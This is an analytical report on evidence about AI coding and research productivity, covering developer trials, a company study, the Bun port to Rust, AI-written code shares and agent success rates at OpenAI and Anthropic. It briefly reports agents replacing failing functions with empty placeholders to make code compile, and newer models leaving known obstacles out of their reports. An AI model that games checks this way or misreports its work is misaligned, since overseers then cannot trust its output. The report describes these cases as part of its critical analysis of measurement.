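Both newer estimates point to a speed-up, but their intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because the study missed many of the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

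A single missing task of this kind can change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total by 47 percent, from 38 hours to 20, but the trial would show no effect if the developer didn't submit the tenth task.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others could not say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

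Even with the missing tasks included, the speed-up may not be enormous, at least for tools from late 2025. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to fill in the missing developers and tasks with values deliberately skewed towards high speed-ups, and estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent.

No later trial has removed the doubt about self-reports. In the 2025 trial, developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.80), but they were working 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19). They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If everyone made the same mistake, a reported gain of 50 percent would be no gain, and a reported tripling would be a doubling. One trial of 16 people can't establish a general correction factor, but it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them, as well as how much.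 The same caution applies to staff surveys inside the labs, such as one described by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50 percent boost.

### A company that asked for double the output

Company records avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to give up AI or estimate their own speed. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

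The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Not all of this was due to AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, some of whom never adopted the tools. Their preferred model gives

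multiplier = e^(0.11 + 0.025 ln(1 + *L*))

where *L* is the number of lines AI had already written for that developer. At the start *L* is zero and the gain is about 12 percent. At the level of use the company had reached by April 2026, the multiplier is 1.46, and He and colleagues treat this as their main estimate. A separate month-by-month analysis found a gain of about 1.5 times after three months with the tools and 2 times after nine. This may explain part of the disagreement between studies, because a short trial would mostly measure the initial 12 percent.

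The estimated effect depends a good deal on the method. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, gave gains of just 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute much of the growth in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more.

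He and colleagues found little sign that developers inflated their pull request counts to meet the target, for instance by splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features rose faster than pull requests in general. Bug fixes rose faster still, but the records do not show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

Work also piled up at code review. The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took on more of the reviewing, and by the end they checked 84 percent of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, which is evidence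 against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss code that works now and becomes hard to maintain later.

He and colleagues describe the results as an "upper envelope" for the industry. The company is young and keen on AI, has many new codebases, and put no cap on spending. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Even there, the gain was concentrated in repositories created since 2022, where adopting AI raised output by 44 percent. In older repositories the gain was 12 percent and not statistically significant, which fits METR's 2025 result on large, mature projects.

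### From commits to releases

Pull requests are still an intermediate step toward published software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each stage from lines of code to published software for more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's internal data on which tools each developer used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption may have been using it privately.

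One study distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that take a task and work unattended. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180 percent. The effect of using all three shrinks at each stage of development after the commit.

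| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, giving the two equal weight purely for illustration,

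output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI-assisted work coming in, *H* is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 percent. Even unlimited *A* raises it by only 26 percent unless people also do more.

Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines per forecast hour of work. Releases may also contain more new features than they used to, so counting releases would understate the gain. Developers who recently adopted agents may not have published the results yet.

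App store data provide a check that does not depend on how developers organise their work. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose, sharply on two of the four platforms, but their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data do not show whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because users need time to find them.

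The app-store result matters less for an AI lab, which does not need an audience for its internal tools. The difference between 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases is more relevant. A large increase in the code a team writes does not show how much more finished work it produces, but the increase in finished work is probably much smaller.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Some jobs avoid most of this loss because almost nothing has to happen after the code passes its tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner, its creator, wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude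 Fable 5.

He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. The first complete draft did not work at all. Fixing one structural problem exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through before running the tests.

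Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. They make over a million checks on each platform. After 11 days, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the result without skipping or deleting any tests. The new version still had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a line of code ran in debugging builds but was left out of release builds, because two similar-looking commands behave differently in the two languages.

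Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, reported that the Rust version handled memory leaks and connection failures it had struggled with before.

The model use for the port would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it. If he is right, the port is among the largest speed-ups anyone has reported, but the year is his own guess, and his employer sells the model. He also says the team would never have spent a year on the port, so it was worth less to them than three engineers' annual output. METR's participants said that they, too, took on different kinds of tasks once they had agents, though on a smaller scale.

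The agents also had more human supervision than the word "unattended" suggests. Sumner watched them for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. Once, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders. That would have been much harder to notice in a job without a million checks.

### How a frontier lab differs

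The four settings differ from a frontier lab in ways that mostly suggest larger gains at the lab, though not all of them do.

Model access and the token budget both clearly raise the lab's uplift. Lab staff can use new models before anyone else, as Sumner did, while the data of He and colleagues end in April 2026. The Bun port cost about as much as a month of Claude Code for 190 developers at the company He and colleagues studied. A lab also pays only the cost of running its own models, not the public price. The lab's limit is computing power, because chips that run coding agents cannot run experiments at the same time.

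The effect of the codebase is less certain. Much research code is probably young, and researchers may discard an experiment script after using it once, which would favour AI, as newer repositories did in the company study. But a lab's code is private, and much of what its engineers know about it may never have been written down. Such unwritten knowledge was one of the likely causes of the slowdown in METR's first trial. Public projects also appear in models' training data, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench showed, so results from open-source work may somewhat overstate how much AI helps on private code.

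A lab's best engineers know their own systems as well as METR's volunteers knew theirs, which leaves AI less room to help. But they have also used agents heavily for longer than almost anyone, and in He and colleagues' study of one company, the gain grew with use. Junior and senior engineers there gained about equally. I expect practice with agents to matter more than expertise in the code now that the models are stronger, but no study here measures both.

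An "upper envelope" for ordinary companies may therefore be too low for coding at a frontier lab. But more tokens and better models do not add reviewers, and cutting back on human review is riskier for a lab, because a bug in an evaluation may go unnoticed, while users will usually report a broken website.

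## How much code AI writes at the labs

AI labs often measure the use of coding agents by the share of their own code that AI writes. This share drew wide attention after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions, fit the code to other people's work and judge whether it was secure.

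### Scoring the forecast

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant all code, the forecast was wrong. Six months later, the news site The Information asked Anthropic's model Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but in January, Fortune (2026) gave a similar range of 20 to 40 percent at most businesses. Fortune also judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic.

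Amodei had already said in October 2025 that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of its customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. When his interviewer, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, asked whether Claude was writing 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

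AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using private conversations with Anthropic staff and Amodei's public statements. He concluded that AI wrote about 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50 percent across the company. The company-wide figure would be closer to 90 percent if it included all useful code, such as single-use scripts. He expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

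Anthropic's later figures suggest that Greenblatt was roughly right. Claude's share of merged code was over 80 percent after 14 months, and the company reported over 90 percent after 18, though it may have counted differently. On the stricter reading, Amodei's prediction was up to a year too early. In early 2026 he played down the milestone himself, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it had happened "at least at some places" but was "a very weak criterion".

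### What each company counts

| Company | Date | AI's share | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines that it can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to its codebase |
| Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
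| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | The same |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | The same |
| Yandex | November 2026 | 90% | New lines written with AI's help |

Anthropic explains in a footnote that its May figure of over 80 percent covers only lines merged to production, while its leaders' figure of 90 percent or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system misses some lines that Claude wrote, and because the lines it does not attribute to Claude include files that other software generated automatically, rather than code people wrote.

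The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Greenblatt had asked the company to publish its number in a more formal document and explain exactly how it had measured it. The prospectus meets the first request, since a company can face legal claims over misleading statements in such a document. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that no outside party has verified some of its operating figures, and it has a commercial interest in the number because it sells Claude.

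Google's figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that they cover code approved by engineers. It contrasts them with a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking software, in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42 percent of their code in 2025. Yandex, the Russian technology company, uses a similarly loose definition, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*. Its 90 percent includes any new line written with AI's help, so Yandex could report the same share as Anthropic even if AI did much less of the work at Yandex.

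Claims about OpenAI are harder to compare because they often concern individuals. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported on engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who had stopped writing code by hand, including Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had written none for more than two months. These engineers show what an enthusiast with good access to the tools can do, but the average share of code written by AI across a company can be much lower.

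### One week of work under two rules

The share of code written by AI depends on which code counts and who gets credit for a line that both a person and an AI worked on. Suppose an engineer at a lab spends a week building a new evaluation. An agent drafts 500 lines, and she rewrites 200 of them before merging. She types another 300 herself, and a build tool generates 200 lines of configuration. The agent also writes 2,000 lines of scripts for checking her data and drawing charts, and she deletes them after one use.

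The first rule counts only merged lines and credits each to whoever wrote its final version. The second counts all the code she used except the build tool's output, and credits each line to whoever drafted it.

| Code from the week | Lines | AI's lines, first rule | AI's lines, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's draft, merged unchanged | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Agent's draft, rewritten by the engineer | 200 | 0 | 200 |
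| Typed by the engineer | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated by the build tool | 200 | 0 | Not counted |
| Agent's one-off scripts | 2,000 | Not counted | 2,000 |
| AI's share | | 300 of 1,000 = 30% | 2,500 of 2,800 = 89% |

Most of the difference comes from the discarded scripts. A rule that counted only merged lines but credited whoever wrote the first draft would give 50 percent. The definition could matter even more at a real lab, where agents often run experiments whose code nobody needs to keep.

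Code-completion tools have their own measure:

share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + typed characters)

This leaves out code that the programmer pastes in, and it counts a suggestion as fully AI-written even if she rewrites it after accepting it. A stricter measure is how much AI-written code survives. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命* describes a test among 29,000 Google developers that compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a model Google had trained on its own code. With the specialised model, the share of AI-written lines unchanged after 14 days was 16.8 percent higher. Survival is some evidence that the code was useful, though a line can also survive because nobody has looked at it again.

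### From 8 times as much code to 45

The other common measure is how much code each engineer produces. At Anthropic, output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the 8-fold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

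Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. As with the Bun port, the result was worth less to the company than that labour, which is presumably why nobody had done it by hand.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that the multiple rose to more than 45 in the next quarter. More than a fivefold increase in one quarter would be extraordinary, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. The earlier one describes merged code and a "typical" engineer, while the later one is an average of code "contributed", which a few people running very large numbers of agents could pull up. Still, the volume has grown a great deal.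 Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported in October that Anthropic had replaced GitHub with its own system, Scion, which better suits the scale of its work.

The share and the multiple can be checked against each other. If engineers produce *M* times as much code as in 2024 and AI writes a share *s* of it, then

code not credited to AI, relative to all code in 2024 = *M*(1 − *s*)

With *M* = 8 and *s* = 0.8, engineers would be typing 1.6 times as much code as they did in 2024. With *M* = 45 and *s* = 0.9, they would be typing 4.5 times as much, which is hard to believe of people who spend their days directing agents. If both figures cover the same code, much of the remaining tenth is probably automatically generated files or work by Claude that the system failed to attribute. Engineers who typed as much as they had in 2024 would account for only about 2 percent of the total. Above 90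 percent, then, Claude's share has little room left to rise and depends more on how the code is counted than on what Claude can do.

### Code quality and the review bottleneck

Anthropic divides code quality into whether the code works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. For the first, it cites a steady fall over a year in how often staff correct Claude or take over from it. For the second, it relies on staff opinion. Many staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, and the company expects it to be better within the year. These staff have watched the code closely, but they work for the company that sells the model. It may be too early to judge whether the code is easy to build on, since such problems tend to appear when someone has to change it months later.

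Engineers also have to review all this code. One who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read 8 times as much at the same speed. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone can merge them. The company tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since good engineers had missed those bugs. But Anthropic's engineers had written that code, so the test does not show how well Claude finds mistakes in code written by another copy of Claude, which might have the same blind spots.

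The bottleneck also appears outside AI labs. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted coding agents at different times. Agents increased the amount of code, but the companies did not complete significantly more tasks or product features. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49 percent, the share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled, and comments per change rose by 35 percent.

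A company with more code than its staff can read has to let some of it wait, read less of it, or trust an automated reviewer. Changes waited longer for review at the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed less and AI reviewed more, which is a riskier choice for a frontier lab.

Agents also have to wait for people before there is anything to review. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found its agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

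### Does writing most of the code mean replacing the engineers?

A 90 percent share is compatible with very different gains. Engineers could hand over nine-tenths of their typing and produce the same amount of code as before. Or they could type as much as ever while AI adds nine lines for each of theirs. In the second case, if an AI-written line is worth a fraction *v* of a hand-written one,

output relative to before = 1 + 9*v*

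Greenblatt guessed that a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. One reader replied that he would be surprised by anything below 4 times, since developers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge. In this simple model, Greenblatt's view requires *v* below about 0.11 and the reader's requires at least 0.33, and line counts can't show which is right.

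Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, made a more basic objection to Amodei. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, already write "all the lines of software" in one sense, and programmers are still needed. Amodei agreed that lines and productivity are different things. He said AI would go from writing 90 percent of lines to writing all of them, then to doing 90 percent of an engineer's whole tasks, including setting up clusters, testing features and writing memos, and then to doing all of today's tasks. Engineers would still have new, higher-level work at that point, he said, and demand for them would fall by 90 percent only later.

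His own estimates of the productivity gains vary widely. In October 2025, around the time he said the 90 percent forecast had come true, he described teams as roughly 10 times as productive. A few months later he put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. The tenfold figure seems to describe the output of particular teams, and the later one the progress of the whole company.

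Anthropic's hiring suggests the same. According to Infobae, Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, while Claude went from writing almost none of the company's code to writing nearly all of it. The total includes sales and other staff, and a company with revenue growing this fast would hire anyway. Junior staff also fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hiring, as one would expect if agents are taking over the routine tasks that beginners used to do.

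None of this settles whether Anthropic has reached the Automated Coder milestone, because the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how well the agents would work without anyone directing them.

The share of code that AI writes is better evidence of direction. At Google it tripled in 18 months, and engineers had to approve the code throughout. At Anthropic it rose from almost nothing to over 80 percent of merged code in 15 months, a large change in what engineers will trust an agent to write. A measure that could still change is the share of code that goes into production without a person reading it, together with how often that code fails.

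## The labs' records of research work done by agents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published records based on their own researchers' sessions with agents. These records give more direct evidence than counts of AI-written lines of whether an agent finished a research job and how much help it needed. Unlike benchmarks, they cover actual work at the labs that build the models, but each company used its own AI to do much of the grading.

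### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would itself advance deep learning and AI safety research under human supervision.

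The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction a person may give. An agent that finished a three-day task once in five attempts, with a researcher correcting it every hour, might qualify. OpenAI's figures suggest its agents are better than that but still far from a dependable junior colleague. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That was the longest range in the headline figures OpenAI published in November, so those figures do not cover tasks lasting the "few days" in the definition.

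### Agent-workdays

OpenAI measures its agents' work in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

The figure measures how long the agents ran, whether or not anyone could use the results, so Fortune (2026) misread it when it described agents as producing more than three days of research output for each day that people work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

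The November figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, up from 0.5 in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The November figure is per calendar day, including weekends. For someone who works five days a week, that is about 8 agent-workdays per working day (5.7 × 7/5), so the comparable increase since August is roughly from 3 to 8. The 5.7 figure is equivalent to two agents running almost around the clock for every researcher.

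Researchers' use of agents varies a lot. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their busiest, and over a tenth were running at least 16. At public prices, the median researcher used just over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

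Agents' running time can grow without any increase in finished work, for example when they repeat failed jobs. OpenAI found that its researchers were each running more experiments, with a record in August, but the company also had more chips than in 2025.

Researchers' requests for help from colleagues are a less obvious record but probably better evidence, because researchers don't stop asking for help just to improve a statistic. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. The decline suggests that researchers find agents good enough to ask first, although questions would also fall if researchers accepted agents' wrong answers.

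### How a classifier produces a success rate

OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines other agents' work, to find out how often agents succeed. For each task, OpenAI needs an estimate of how long a person would have taken, evidence of how the task turned out, and a record of whether the researcher had to step in. It counts only tasks whose true outcome it can establish.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to launch a training run on a new dataset. If the run starts with the right settings, the task is a success. If it crashes and she relaunches it herself, the task is a failure. But if she closes the session and never mentions the run again, the classifier may not be able to tell. OpenAI's September chart leaves out such cases, so

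success rate = successes / (successes + failures)

This could matter a lot if many outcomes are unclear. With 30 successes, 35 failures and 35 unclear cases, the formula gives 46 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 65 percent.

OpenAI estimates in its November report that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The September chart also counted successes in which a person intervened, and Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

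Random grading errors would make the rise look smaller. If the classifier mislabelled one task in ten regardless of outcome, a true increase from 23 to 46 percent would look like an increase from 28 to 47. Errors that favour newer models are more worrying because they could exaggerate the rise. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its latest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A classifier that relied on the agents' own accounts could therefore overrate each new model more than the last, even if OpenAI never changed the classifier.

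### What researchers choose to delegate

The 46 percent applies only to tasks that researchers gave to agents, not to all of OpenAI's research. Researchers presumably keep some tasks for themselves because they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what its staff delegate.

Agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with others from TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so the rows may overlap.

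| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

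A change in the mix of tasks can therefore raise the overall rate without any change in the agents. If researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, and *m* is the share that is monitoring, then

overall success rate = 0.79*m* + 0.25(1 − *m*)

Increasing monitoring from 20 to 40 percent of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36 to 47 percent. OpenAI found that agent use grew in every category between January and August, but especially in technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates in the table. Sorting tasks by length does not remove the effect of the task mix, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour inference job fall in the same range.

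Changes in the mix of tasks could also have lowered the success rate, since OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. In the two-task example, the share of monitoring would have to grow by 43 percentage points to produce the whole 23-point rise, so the agents have probably improved as well. Rerunning a fixed set of March tasks with October's agents would show how much they have improved.

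In the table, agents do better at analysis and communication than at building things, which is surprising because coding is supposed to be their strength. This may be partly because some kinds of work can be judged more strictly than others. Serving code has to run quickly and correctly on a live system, whereas a status update only has to satisfy its reader. A monitoring session in which nothing goes wrong is probably an easy success too, so the 79 percent success rate for monitoring does not mean that agents catch 79 percent of faults.

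### Shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest

OpenAI's two October figures can be converted into time horizons like METR's. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are the typical task lengths in the two ranges, fitting METR's type of curve to both points gives a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes, respectively. These estimates are rough because two points determine the whole curve and the 80 percent values lie outside the range of the data.

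Naam used more of the data and adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. He also estimated an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI. For Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, his estimate is about nine minutes. He estimates that extrapolating from benchmarks would predict 80 percent horizons 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

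Some of this gap exists because METR bases its task lengths on a newcomer's speed, and Naam accepts that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. The 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to bad requests. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to finish 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. The 50 percent horizon is a fairer comparison, and by this rough calculation it more than doubled in seven months. It is still far below the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, so benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long a task a researcher can safely hand over.

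### Who had the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two of its models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with all of the ideas they named, though models had helped to implement those ideas.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, the answer was different only in pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a large body of text. Researchers there described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both models.

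The second case is notable because agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval did badly at getting a promising method to work. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that its developers had already shown to work. But these are recollections from a small group, and credit is hard to divide after a long conversation. A researcher who asks an agent for twenty suggestions and develops one of them could reasonably call the idea her own or the agent's. The question also covers only ideas that ended up in a finished model, so the answers don't show how many of Codex's suggestions were useless.

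Agents seem to make few of the decisions at OpenAI. High-level planning accounted for a tiny fraction of the text they generated up to August, though this measure would understate planning because it takes few words compared with coding. Staff still rate themselves above the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone runs it at scale. One pre-training researcher thought people still had better judgement about ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

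### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has tried to summarise the automation of its research in one number, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task when it can complete most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. That definition is almost the same as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which is one step above doing large chunks of a task under close direction.

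In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. None of the tasks it measured ran with full autonomy.

The steep rise partly reflects the use of a threshold. Suppose a lab's work consists of 100 equally important tasks, and 26 of them move from level 3 to level 4 while the others stay the same. The share that AI leads rises from 0 to 26 percent, but the average rating rises by only about a quarter of a level. Progress below the threshold does not count, so if 50 tasks moved from level 1 to level 3, the work would change greatly but the index would stay the same. The number of tasks at each level would be more informative than the share that AI leads.

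Anthropic acknowledges that its own models produced the ratings. Claude might rate Claude's work too generously, or might not see how much a person did outside the recorded session. The very low February figure suggests that the raters did not give Claude credit for everything, and a constant bias would affect the trend less than the level. But a lab that used its newest model as the rater each time could not assume a constant bias.

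### The 76 percent success rate on open-ended work

Anthropic also sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions into trivial, routine and substantial tasks and open-ended problems, and has another copy of Claude grade each session. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

Anthropic reports that the success rate on the most open-ended problems reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

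Anthropic's 76 percent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, because Anthropic sorts problems by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would need. How open-ended a problem is doesn't determine how long it takes. Crashes are also a favourable kind of open-ended problem, because it is obvious when the jobs stop crashing. Deciding whether an experimental result is worth following up is just as open-ended, but the session may not show who was right.

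Anthropic notes that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations. The judge may also miss errors that nobody had found by the end of the session, and it might mistake a good session for one that needed correcting if the researcher changed her mind halfway through.

### Staff surveys

Both companies have also asked their staff how much the agents help, in several different ways.

| When | Who answered | Comparison | Typical answer |
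|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 130 staff in Anthropic's research teams | Output with Mythos Preview or with no AI | 4 times as much (median) |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in informal Slack polls | Productivity with the best internal model or with no AI | About 12 times |
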